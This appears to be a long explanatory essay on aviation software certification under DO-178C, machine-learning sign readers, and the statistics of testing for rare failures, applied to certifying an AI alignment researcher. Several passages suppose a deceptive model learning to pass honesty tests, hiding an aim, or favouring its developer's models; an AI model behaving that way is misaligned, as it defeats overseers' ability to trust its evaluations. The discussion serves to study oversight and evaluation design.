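Before anyone writes the program, safety engineers work out what could happen if the function failed. If the spoilers stay down after landing, the aircraft needs more runway and may run off the end. If they rise too early, the aircraft drops. In 1970 the co-pilot of an Air Canada DC-8 opened the spoilers by mistake about 60 feet above the runway at Toronto, and all 109 people on board died in the crash that followed. The engineers would therefore class an uncommanded opening near the ground as catastrophic and software that could cause it as level A.

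| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 69 |
| C | Major: discomfort, possibly injuries | 62 |
| D | Minor: slightly reduced safety margins or more work for the crew | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The counts come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing flight software. At least for the top three levels, they match the lists in *Explicate '78*, a NASA study for the FAA (Holloway and Graydon, 2018). Level B adds seven objectives to level C: three on whether the software suits the computer it will run on, three on whether people can verify it, and one on test coverage. Level A adds two more. The largest increase is from level D to level C. Level D developers mainly have to show that the finished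 program meets its top-level requirements, while level C developers also have to show that the detailed design and source code are sound.

### Requirements, code and the people who check them

The manufacturer sends the authority a plan that gives the software's level and explains how the developers will meet each objective. The developers then work from the general to the particular. For the spoilers, with made-up details, the steps might be:

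1. The system requirement is to raise the spoilers after touchdown if the pilot has armed them.
2. A high-level software requirement is to raise them when they are armed and either the landing-gear struts are compressed or the wheels are turning faster than 70 knots.
3. A low-level requirement is to average the last four wheel-speed readings before comparing them with 70.
4. A programmer writes source code to do this, and a compiler turns it into the executable program.

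Developers keep records that link each item to the ones above and below it, from requirements down to code and tests. A reviewer can use these records to check that code implements every requirement and a test covers it, and that every piece of code is there because a requirement calls for it. Nobody can do the second check on the individual weights of a neural network. If a programmer had left in a routine that raised the spoilers for maintenance checks, the reviewer would find no requirement for it. The inspectors at Darlington also looked for code that no requirement called for.

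Developers also add requirements of their own. They might decide that if two wheel-speed sensors disagree, the program should treat the wheels as stopped. No system requirement covers this choice, and it could delay the spoilers on a wet runway. DO-178C confusingly calls such a requirement "derived", although it does not derive from any higher requirement. The developers have to send it to the safety engineers, who consider whether it creates a hazard.

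For some objectives, DO-178C requires independence, meaning that someone other than the author must do the checking. According to Holloway and Graydon's lists, level B requires independence for 13 more objectives than level C, and level A extends it further. So a good part of what a manufacturer pays for at the higher levels is independent checking.

Configuration control links this evidence to the right program. Developers label every version of every requirement, test and program, review each change, and record every problem. They also control their tools, because a new compiler version may produce slightly different code from the same source. EASA also expects people to be able to check the software's part number after loading it into the aircraft. To change an approved program, developers must analyse what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks.

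A tool needs its own approval, called qualification, if developers use it to replace some of their work and do not verify its output. The strictest of the five qualification levels applies to a tool that generates part of a level A program, because it could insert an error. A tool that only measures test coverage could at worst miss an error, so its developers must provide much less evidence. Compilers usually do not need qualification because developers test the compiled program. At level A, developers must also verify any machine code that they cannot trace back to the source. This partly answers the complaint about the compiler at Darlington, though the engineers at Sizewell B went further.

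The authority starts reviewing the software before it is finished. The FAA has traditionally done this in four stages. It reviews the plans first, then the requirements, design and code when about half of that material exists, then the tests when verification is about half done, and finally the complete package. The reviewers are FAA engineers or people the agency has authorised to act for it. They typically pick a few requirements and trace each one to the code and the tests, or start from the code and work back. Like the Canadian regulators with their "slice", they see only a sample. The company must submit some documents, including a final summary of what the developers did, and show the authority any others on request. If the authority is satisfied, it approves the software as part of the aircraft or equipment.

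### The coverage rule for level A

Developers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercise. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own, which is called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC).

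The spoiler program contains the decision "A and (B or C)", where the letters stand for conditions and not software levels. A means that the pilot has armed the spoilers, B that the struts are compressed, and C that the wheels are spinning fast enough. Four tests satisfy the rule:

| Test | A: armed | B: struts compressed | C: wheels spinning | Spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | up |
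| 2 | no | yes | no | down |
| 3 | yes | no | no | down |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | up |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three conditions have only eight possible combinations, so this saves few tests, but the saving grows quickly with more conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations but usually needs only 11 tests.

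Tests 1 and 2 would satisfy the level B rule. If a programmer forgot about the wheels and wrote "A and B", the code would pass both tests but fail test 4.

Even so, a wrong program can pass all four tests. Suppose the programmer wrote code that raises the spoilers if they are armed and *exactly one* of the other two conditions is true. This code gives the right answer for every test in the table, and the tests satisfy MC/DC for it too. But on a normal landing, with the struts compressed and the wheels spinning, the spoilers would stay down. A competent tester would surely try a normal landing because the requirement covers it, but she could satisfy MC/DC without doing so.

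MC/DC doesn't help with missing requirements either. If the spoilers should stay down whenever the engines are at high thrust, but nobody wrote that requirement, the code has no such condition to cover. MC/DC also doesn't show that 70 knots is the right speed or that the program responds quickly enough.

In *Scientific Certification*, the computer scientist John Rushby warns that automatically generated tests can achieve MC/DC and still be very poor at finding errors. He also reports a view that the rule's real benefit is making developers write very detailed requirements before they run any tests, because the tests must come from the requirements and cannot reach full coverage otherwise. If part of a decision remains untested, developers have to find out whether they forgot a test, wrote a vague requirement or included code that should not be there.

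### Why the objectives give no failure rate

Aviation authorities set numerical targets for hazards. A catastrophic failure condition should arise no more than about once in a billion flight hours. This target applies to the failure condition, which broken hardware can also cause. Rapita Systems prints the figure beside level A, which could give the impression that level A software fails no more often than that. But a company that has met all 71 objectives has not shown that its program meets this or any other failure rate.

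Suppose that the strut signal and the wheel signal each come from a pair of sensors that must agree, and that any one sensor gives a false "on the ground" reading once in 100,000 flight hours. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that both sensors in at least one pair are wrong in the same hour is about

2 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰

or one in five billion, which is comfortably inside the target. The calculation has no term for a programming error that raises the spoilers whatever the sensors read. The safety engineers rely on the level A objectives to keep such errors out, partly because nobody could run a program for long enough to measure so low a rate. The operator of Sizewell B, by contrast, had to defend a figure for how often its protection system would fail on demand.

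### The argument that DO-178C leaves implicit

If meeting DO-178C's objectives yields no failure rate, it is not obvious why meeting them should justify confidence, and the document offers little explanation. In work for the FAA, Michael Holloway of NASA set out to reconstruct the missing argument. *Explicate '78* contains the final version. Holloway and Graydon used DO-178C's own words where they could and wrote the argument down before judging it. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed their work.

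Simplified, the main argument runs like this:

1. The high-level requirements correctly carry out the system requirements assigned to the software.
2. The executable program correctly carries out the high-level requirements.
3. The system requirements, together with any derived ones, include everything the software must do for the aircraft to be safe.
4. So the software does its job at an acceptable level of safety.

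DO-178C requires developers to produce evidence that a program meets its requirements, but not that those requirements are enough for safety. A program can correctly implement a requirement that causes an aircraft to crash. Holloway and Graydon accept the step from correctness to safety only because a separate team of safety engineers is supposed to supply adequate requirements and review the derived ones.

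A second argument concerns how far to trust the evidence. It covers planning, configuration control, quality assurance, checks on the tests and dealings with the authority. According to Holloway and Graydon, every difference between levels A and B falls within this argument. The developers of a level A program give more reasons to believe that it meets its requirements than they would at level B, but they don't claim that it does anything different.

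The reconstruction contains almost nothing about particular development methods. DO-178C suggests activities for meeting each objective, but a company can do the work in any order and, if the authority agrees, substitute other activities, so process assurance is somewhat less rigid than its name suggests.

Some of the argument's assumptions are easy to miss. One is that the safety engineers chose the right software level, since a dangerous program assigned to level D would get far less scrutiny than it needed. The documents used as evidence should also be complete, but no objective directly requires anyone to show that the software requirements are. The requirements must also be "accurate", a term DO-178C never defines.

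The largest gap is in the reasoning that connects the objectives to the conclusion. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found no stated reason why a set of objectives was sufficient, so they had to write, in effect, that meeting the objectives is enough because the document treats it as enough. Members of the committee that developed DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. They broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed, but not on why, and they disagreed even more about which objectives should apply at which level.

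Experts don't agree on what each DO-178C objective contributes. A manufacturer of ordinary flight software can tolerate this because it is doing roughly what others have done before. The disagreement is a more serious problem for a company proposing a substitute, which can't show that a new kind of evidence is as good as an objective without knowing what the objective contributes.

Holloway and Graydon still find the main arguments generally adequate if the safety process is sound. They think the supporting arguments can be judged only with the details of a real project, which may be a good reason for the FAA to approve software only for specific products. They also wonder whether safety work and software development can remain separate as programs take over more of an aircraft's functions.

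### What the accident record shows

Defenders of DO-178C usually point to its results. In papers from 2013 and 2015, which *Explicate '78* reprints, Holloway wrote that no fatal commercial aircraft accident had been attributed to a software failure. New Electronics' *Meeting critical aerospace requirements with DO-178B* makes a weaker claim, that no accident has been "solely attributed to software". The difference matters because most air accidents have several causes, so software could contribute to many crashes without being the sole cause of any.

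Software also "fails," in this sense, only when it departs from its requirements. In 1993 a Lufthansa A320 ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw, and two people died. Its software held the ground spoilers down until both main struts were compressed or the wheels were spinning fast enough, much like the example above. The aircraft landed fast, with one side touching first, and the spoilers took about nine seconds to start opening. The software had done what its designers specified, and investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions. The A320 was designed before DO-178B existed, but a company could meet every objective in DO-178C and still produce software with the same problem if its safety engineers had written the same requirement. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, also involved software that largely followed its specification.

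A count of fatal accidents leaves out errors that people survived. In 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 suddenly pitched up after leaving Perth because a software error had let a navigation unit use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The crew recovered and nobody was hurt. Three years later, a Qantas A330 pitched down twice over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One unit had sent bursts of false data in a pattern that the designers of the flight-control software had not allowed for. Certification had not caught these errors, and the outcomes depended partly on the pilots and on how high the aircraft were flying.

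But software has also prevented accidents. Accidents in which crews flew working aircraft into the ground were once among the most common, and Holloway notes that software-based warning systems have nearly eliminated them. Many more people would probably have died if regulators had kept software off airliners until somebody could guarantee it.

This is good evidence that coding errors in certified software very rarely kill airline passengers, but much weaker evidence that people specify the software well, a task DO-178C leaves to others.

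It is also hard to tell how much of the record is due to DO-178C. Practically all modern airliner software has gone through some edition of it, so there is no comparable group of aircraft without it. Other possible explanations are that pilots can often take over, redundant computers can mask a fault, manufacturers tend to reuse designs that have worked, and investigators look into incidents before they become disasters. After the Malaysia Airlines incident, for example, the FAA ordered operators of the 777 to replace the faulty software. An AI researcher could meet objectives as strict as those for level A and still have nobody who, like those pilots, could see within seconds that something was wrong. Holloway considers the evidence for DO-178B's success strong, but allows that at worst the standard may simply not have got in the way.

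Rushby's *Explaining Software Certification* similarly finds that certification seems to work for passenger aircraft, trains and nuclear power, at least where there are public data, though perhaps less well for medical devices. Rushby thinks people should find out how and why it works before they change the method or extend it to other fields. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) expected certification to get harder as aircraft systems interacted more with each other and with air traffic control. Holloway cautions that without knowing why the method has worked, nobody can confidently predict that it will keep working as software becomes more complex and autonomous.

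## Whether process assurance could certify AI judgment

Pilots taxiing at an airport read signs beside the tarmac to know where they are and which runways they must not enter. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a neural network to find these signs in pictures from a camera on the aircraft. The network draws a box around each sign and classifies it as an instruction or as information, and ordinary text-recognition software reads the lettering. They then worked through DO-178C's objectives to see whether the network could meet them.

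The software level depends on what the aircraft does with the result, so the same network could need a different level in each of three uses. If the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them, a mistake has little effect and level D is enough. If it brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a warning at a "do not enter" sign, Dmitriev and colleagues assign level C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, it needs level A or B.

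### The sign reader at level D

Half of Level D's 26 objectives concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the authority, and hardly depend on the kind of software. Two more did not apply, which left 11.

The difficulty was the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, had proposed treating a trained network as the software's low-level requirements, because programmers can turn its arithmetic directly into code. Level D has no objectives for low-level requirements, so nobody has to explain the weights. The team counted the training images among the high-level requirements, because they determine what the network does at least as much as any written requirement, and reviewed them for accuracy and consistency.

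The team generated about 1,000 images with a flight simulator, kept 500 and added about 50 frames from YouTube videos of aircraft taxiing. The network had to detect at least 95% of the signs, and it eventually detected more than 99% of those in the test images. The team traced earlier failures mainly to conditions with too few training images and to imprecise bounding boxes in the simulated data, corrected both and retrained the network. This is normal debugging, but once developers have used test images to guide it, a high score on those images is weaker evidence of how the network will perform at airports it has never seen.

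Dmitriev and colleagues set aside three of the 11 objectives, which cover the software's architecture and getting it to run on the aircraft's computer, because these raise no special problem for a neural network. They addressed the other eight by review and testing, and concluded that a level D network could meet every objective. That conclusion is believable, but largely because level D requires so little.

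### Two networks for level C

Level C adds objectives for the detailed design, which here means the network itself. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, in *Runway Sign Classifier*, analysed 23 of the additional objectives. They met 14 directly, again mostly by review and testing. For four more, they tested the trained network in place of the final program. They count the other five as justified by the system's architecture, though their own table does this for only four:

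- reporting derived requirements to the safety engineers
- tracing the detailed design to the requirements
- covering the detailed design with tests
- running every statement of the code in tests.

The fifth, on how parts of the program exchange data and control, was outside the study.

The architecture adds a second network, with 50 layers where the first has 19. Different people built the two in different programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A conventional program, the safety monitor, blocks the output if the networks classify a sign differently or if their boxes overlap too little:

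overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one box

The monitor requires an overlap of at least 0.32 between the boxes the two networks draw around a sign. Suppose each box is 40 pixels wide and 15 high, but the second is 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 20 × 15 = 300 pixels and together cover 600 + 600 − 300 = 900, so the overlap is 300 / 900, or about 0.33. The monitor would accept this, although the boxes are offset by half a sign's width.

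Dmitriev and colleagues chose the minimum so that the system would be available more than 95% of the time. Safety depends on how often both networks make the same mistake, which the paper does not report. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs is a good reason not to assume that this rate is tiny. One of the statistics behind the minimum must also be wrong. The reported overlaps have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that mean cannot have a standard deviation above 0.47.

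The team claims level C only for the combination, and each network has to meet only level D. This is the team's own analysis, which a regulator might not accept. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will not lower the level of a machine-learning component just because it is part of a larger system. How EASA would treat two dissimilar networks with a monitor is less clear.

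### Why tracing and coverage lose their meaning

A very small network can show what goes wrong. The spoiler program described earlier had to raise the spoilers if the pilot had armed them (A) and either the struts were compressed (B) or the wheels were spinning fast enough (C). A network with a single artificial neuron can do the same job. Let each letter be 1 for yes and 0 for no, and raise the spoilers if

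2A + B + C > 2.5

This gives the right answer in all eight possible cases. Now suppose that training had produced slightly different numbers:

A + B + C > 1.5

This version raises the spoilers, even if the pilot has not armed them, whenever the struts are compressed and the wheels are spinning fast, as they are on every take-off run.

Measuring structural coverage would not reveal the difference. Both versions run the same code, which does one sum and one comparison. Any single test runs every statement, and two tests, one on each side of the limit, satisfy even the level A rule. In an ordinary program, the rule requires developers to test each condition because the conditions are visible in the code, but here they are hidden in the numbers. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that one test can give 100% coverage of a large network because every neuron takes part in every calculation. Researchers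 have proposed measuring which neurons the tests activate instead, but Dmitriev and colleagues note that someone would still have to work out how much neuron coverage to require at each software level.

Tracing fails for a related reason. In the one-neuron network, an engineer can still explain that one weight is 2 because arming has to count for more than either of the other signals. A network that recognises images typically has millions of weights, and none of them corresponds to a particular requirement, such as detecting three signs in one picture. A network also has no separate routines for a reviewer to check against the requirements.

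Developers can trace the data, though. Dmitriev and colleagues tagged each image with the requirements it served, such as fog, dusk or a distance of 12 to 14 metres, and used the tags to look for gaps. Their categories of airport, weather, time of day, distance, height and sideways offset give 1,296 combinations, more than twice the number of images in the first dataset, so it could not include them all. The tags also record only what the developers showed the network, which may differ from what it learned.

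### What regulators would accept in late 2026

EASA extends process assurance to training through learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process well enough for the network to meet its requirements and handle inputs that were not in its training data. They define the operating conditions, show that the data represent them, estimate how well the network will perform on new data, and show that the copy installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept only networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples and then freeze, and it will accept none at level A or B.

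Most of this is still guidance. In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance on more advanced automation and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labelled answers. Large language models were a topic in the research sessions at its September conference.

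SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a machine-learning standard that both the FAA and EASA could accept, as they accept DO-178C. The committee planned to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The first edition covers only levels C and D, because the members could not agree on guidance for A and B. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train their models, but EUROCAE had planned only to analyze the standard's gaps for that technique by mid-2027.

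The FAA has worked from individual applications. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells developers to use existing rules unless they are clearly inadequate, to start with low-risk functions, and to separate "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. It also warns against personifying AI and holds designers and developers accountable.

The clearest case of acceptance is a small network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show that the network complied with the rules at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe this as proof that existing processes can certify machine learning, but the agreement did not approve a product for service. The network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so its developers had a source of correct answers, as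 the engineers at Arkansas did with their FORTRAN program. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) reports that Kyle Ford of Collins told a panel that the aim was to test the route to certification and that the work with the FAA took more than a year.

Other approvals have been slow. Warwick reports in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean had hoped for certification of a traffic detector for small aircraft by early 2025. Bezzecchi and colleagues were still expecting EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year.

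Nuclear regulators have said less about evidence. In September 2024, the NRC, ONR and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission published joint principles for AI in nuclear applications. The regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be, and to apply established safety engineering alongside AI-specific methods. The principles are not requirements that an applicant could meet to gain approval.

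### From reading signs to judging evidence

Some AI software for safety work is close to research. Xcert AI, a finalist in a competition at EASA's September conference, helps engineers with certification. EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output without doing so, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Under this approach, an AI alignment researcher would need qualification if people deferred to it.

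An AI system's software level would depend on what happened if it was wrong. The sign reader can be level D when the pilot looks at the same sign. A company might also call an AI researcher advisory because executives make the final decision, but that label would not justify a lower level if they cannot check its verdict that a powerful model is safe. A wrong verdict could be catastrophic, which corresponds to level A. EASA would not yet accept even a sign reader at that level.

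The sign reader's approach to meeting DO-178C also depended on labelled images, which could serve as requirements because anyone can look at one and say whether the box is in the right place. A company could collect tasks with known answers in the same way for some alignment research, such as improving a benchmark score, but there are no agreed labels for judging whether the evidence shows that a new model is scheming.

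DO-178C's 71 level A objectives fall into groups, which would carry over to a general-purpose model doing alignment research roughly as follows:

| Group | Objectives | Would they carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, configuration management, quality assurance, dealings with the authority | 21 | Yes |
| Developing requirements, design and code | 7 | With changes |
| Checking the requirements | 7 | With changes for scored tasks; no counterpart for open questions |
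| Checking the detailed design | 13 | With changes where tests have known answers; no counterpart for tracing |
| Checking the source code | 9 | Yes, but the code reveals little about behaviour |
| Testing the finished program | 5 | With changes |
| Checking the tests | 9 | Yes for reviewing them; no counterpart for coverage |

The 21 objectives in the first row transfer because they concern how a company organises its work. Configuration management would have to identify the weights, the standing instructions, the tools and the software that runs the model, since a change to any of them could change its research. The company could also keep records of the training data. Dmitriev and colleagues stored their images on a server and used version control for small text files that referred to them. A language model's training data would be vastly larger, but the same principle could apply. People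 outside the training team could check that the team had followed its plan and had reported every failed test.

Other objectives need new content. Robustness tests for the sign reader used poor light and objects that had writing on them but were not signs. For an AI that does research, the tests might include misleading data, a flawed paper by a famous scientist or an instruction hidden in a file. Derived requirements are choices developers make that no higher requirement covers. They would include many of the instructions to people who grade the model's answers, such as whether a confident conclusion should score higher than a hedged one. A safety team could review that choice.

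The rules on tools would be harder to adapt. DO-178C requires the most evidence about tools that generate part of a product. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a version of Claude Opus 4.8. Because that tool is itself a language model, the company would first have to find a way to certify the tool's judgment, which is the same problem it faces with the product.

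The aviation argument rests on two assumptions that do not hold for AI judgment. The first is that safety engineers can supply complete requirements, which nobody can do for open-ended research. The second is that developers can find functions in the software that nobody asked for. An AI's tendency to favour its developer's own models, or to stop investigating once a result seems welcome, would not appear as a stray routine in the code, and interpretability research could not yet rule it out.

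The level C design gets around similar gaps by comparing two networks, but this works only because the monitor can measure how well their boxes agree. If two AI researchers put the chance that a model is scheming at 2% and 9%, someone has to decide whether they agree. If both say 2%, they may have relied on the same mistaken theory. A pilot can look out of the window when a sign is blocked, but a company whose safety verdict is blocked still has a question that people may be unable to answer.

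### Whether a training standard would be worth having

The best reason for a standard is that test results mean little without a record of the training. Suppose a model is equally likely to be honest or deceptive, an honest one always passes a certain honesty test, and a deceptive one passes one time in five. After a pass, the chance that the model is deceptive falls from 50% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 1) ≈ 17%

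But if the developers trained the model on that test, a deceptive model might learn to pass it every time, and the chance would stay at 50%. An outside evaluator who saw only the result could not tell the two situations apart. A standard could require developers to set some tests aside before training, log every use of them and let an independent reviewer inspect the log. It could also require them to slip papers with known errors into the graders' work and record which errors the graders missed. Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI researcher's remaining errors to be the ones its graders fail to notice, so evaluators could use those records to decide where to look.

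None of this requires anyone to understand the weights. It would also let investigators find out which data and model version were involved in a failure. The sign reader's developers found their badly drawn boxes by working back from failures in this way.

The argument against process assurance is that a company could follow every required process perfectly and still produce a model with poor judgment or a hidden aim. In conventional software, a reviewer can use the records to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. With a trained model, the reviewer can trace a requirement only as far as the weights, so the same plans, logs and signatures could accompany a good AI researcher or a bad one. The DO-178 series has been in use for decades, but a training standard for AI systems that do research would have no track record. A certificate might also encourage executives to rely on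 a system they would otherwise have questioned.

The FAA has a milder version of this worry about the SAE and EUROCAE standard, that it concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the deployed system. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties the FAA would rather see developers measure. Several of them, such as precision and expected error, compare the output with a known correct answer, so they would work for a sign reader or a benchmark task but not for a verdict on scheming. Sensitivity, the change in output after a small change in input, is more useful here. An evaluator could give an AI researcher the same ten studies in a different order, or with company names removed, and see whether its estimate of the risk changed. A large change would be a reason to distrust the estimate even though nobody knew the right answer, but a system that was consistently wrong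 would still pass the test.

The objection about paperwork is a convincing argument against approving an AI researcher on its training records alone, but a weaker one against requiring those records. Without them, a regulator could not tell whether the model had been trained on the tests it passed.

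## How much testing can show about rare failures

A company that keeps its test questions out of training still has to decide how many to ask. The number depends mostly on how rare a failure it wants to rule out.

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. It passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p if a system that failed that often would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − confidence and solving for n gives the number of failure-free trials:

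n = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence this is very nearly 3 / p.

| Claim | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| A protection system fails at most once in 10,000 demands | about 30,000 demands | three weeks, at one a minute |
| Flight software fails at most once in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours | 340,000 years on one computer |
| An AI researcher makes at most one serious error in 1,000 judgments | about 3,000 judgments | 60 years for one expert, at a week per check |

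The first is practical, and the engineers at Sizewell B ran tests on about that scale. The second is hopeless. The third is possible but would take 60 person-years, well above the 35 or so that went into verifying the software at Darlington. If the evaluators decided beforehand to tolerate one error, they would need about 4,740 judgments. One serious error in 1,000 might also be too many if the judgments were about whether powerful models are safe to release.

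In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, a study of self-driving cars, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) distinguish this kind of confidence from a 95% probability that the failure rate is low enough. To calculate that probability, an evaluator also has to say how likely a low failure rate was before the test.

### Attempts to get round the billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, considers a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average, so someone testing a single copy would expect to wait 1.14 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

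They then looked for shortcuts. One is to keep fixing bugs, plot how the failure rate falls and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input had dropped from 98% to less than 0.1% over successive versions. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But the last bugs cause failures least often, so finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

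Another approach is to vote among separately written programs and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can confirm that such programs fail independently at the rates that matter. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and engineers could easily accept a failure rate a thousand times too low. A company with several AI reviewers would have the same difficulty, because it would have to measure how often they all missed the same flaw. That takes as many trials as testing a single reviewer to the same standard.

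Butler and Finelli's analysis has one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. A flight-control program receives about ten inputs a second, so it has a huge number of chances to fail on each flight. If a system received only one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it to the same standard in 16 days. The exception helps less with an AI system, even though it might deliver only a few safety verdicts a year. Butler and Finelli add that testers also have to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes much longer than producing it, and for a verdict on a new model this checking is nearly all of the work.

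They concluded that engineers would have to either accept less demanding targets or give up trying to show by experiment that the targets had been met. DO-178C, which sets no failure rate for software, in effect does the second.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing is likely to keep going. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate (in their version, every rate is equally likely), the answer is

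P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000 and a 0.1% chance of running another million. A clean record is therefore a reasonable guide to a much shorter period than the record itself, but it gives only even odds for a period of the same length. Almost the same is true of judgments. A company that had seen 3,000 correct verdicts from an AI researcher, and knew nothing else about it, should expect a roughly 50% chance of at least one error in the next 3,000.

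Evaluators usually know something about a program besides its test results. Littlewood and Strigini worked out what an observer would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program had an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In one of their examples, the observer put that chance at 46% before the test, which raised it only to 50%.

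Confidence might come from the developers' track record. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer began with no view of the method, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes that is 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance of failure. Even this figure assumes that the next system resembles the previous ten, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are. It is doubtful that a new generation of AI models would resemble earlier ones closely enough for the calculation to apply.

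They advised designing plants and aircraft so that nobody has to rely on such extreme figures. They cited a British nuclear guideline that barred engineers from assuming safety software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Some readers took this to mean that testing could never support a claim of failures rarer than one in 10,000 or 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini later denied having set any such limit in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Computers had become fast enough to simulate very long tests, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program that marked the results could be trusted.

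### Adding evidence from before the test

Researchers have since developed conservative Bayesian inference, a cautious way to combine test results with other evidence. The evaluator states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Many detailed sets of beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable result.

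Suppose evaluators are 90% sure, from earlier evidence, that an AI researcher makes a serious error in at most one judgment in 10,000. They want to be 95% sure that it makes at most one in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the good system errs exactly once in 10,000 judgments and the bad one only just more than once in 1,000. After n correct judgments, the odds in favour of the good system are

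(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9999 / 0.999)ⁿ

The odds reach 19 to 1, a probability of 95%, after about 830 judgments, far fewer than 3,000. But if the evaluators had started only 50% sure, they would have needed about 3,270.

The caution matters because the exact form of an evaluator's starting beliefs can greatly affect how much testing is needed, in ways that are easy to miss. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many demands a system must handle without failure before an evaluator can give it a 99% chance of handling the next 46. An evaluator who starts by treating every failure probability as equally likely needs 4,602. One who keeps only the total probability that this assumption gives to each of three broad ranges, and assumes the worst within each range, needs 46,861.

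An AI researcher would therefore need a basis for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at similar systems that passed similar checks and counting how many later proved sound. They also suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that brings a car to a stop. Regulators have decades of experience with protection computers, but none with AI systems that judge whether other AI systems are safe.

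### Real questions and correct marking

The formula assumes that evaluators draw the trials from real use. For a protection system, engineers can list the events it must handle and estimate how often each occurs. A company could draw trials from its past research questions, but the questions it most wants answered will be about models that don't exist yet.

The trials should also be independent, but research judgments often aren't. If 3,000 judgments came from only 100 projects, and one bad assumption tended to spoil every judgment in a project, the evaluators would have something closer to 100 trials. A hundred trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 3 in 100.

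The strength of the evidence also depends on which errors the evaluators count. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that if a log records failures without their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be conservative. A car's software may brake for no reason or fail to brake when it should. An AI that evaluates other models may call a safe model dangerous or a dangerous model safe. If only 30 of the 3,000 test cases involved dangerous models, a perfect score would show with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about one dangerous model in ten.

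Test results also depend on how reliably the markers catch errors. If they overlook half of all errors, 3,000 judgments with no errors found support a claim of one error in 500, not one in 1,000. If they always overlook a particular kind of error, as Bowkis and colleagues fear, more trials will not reveal it.

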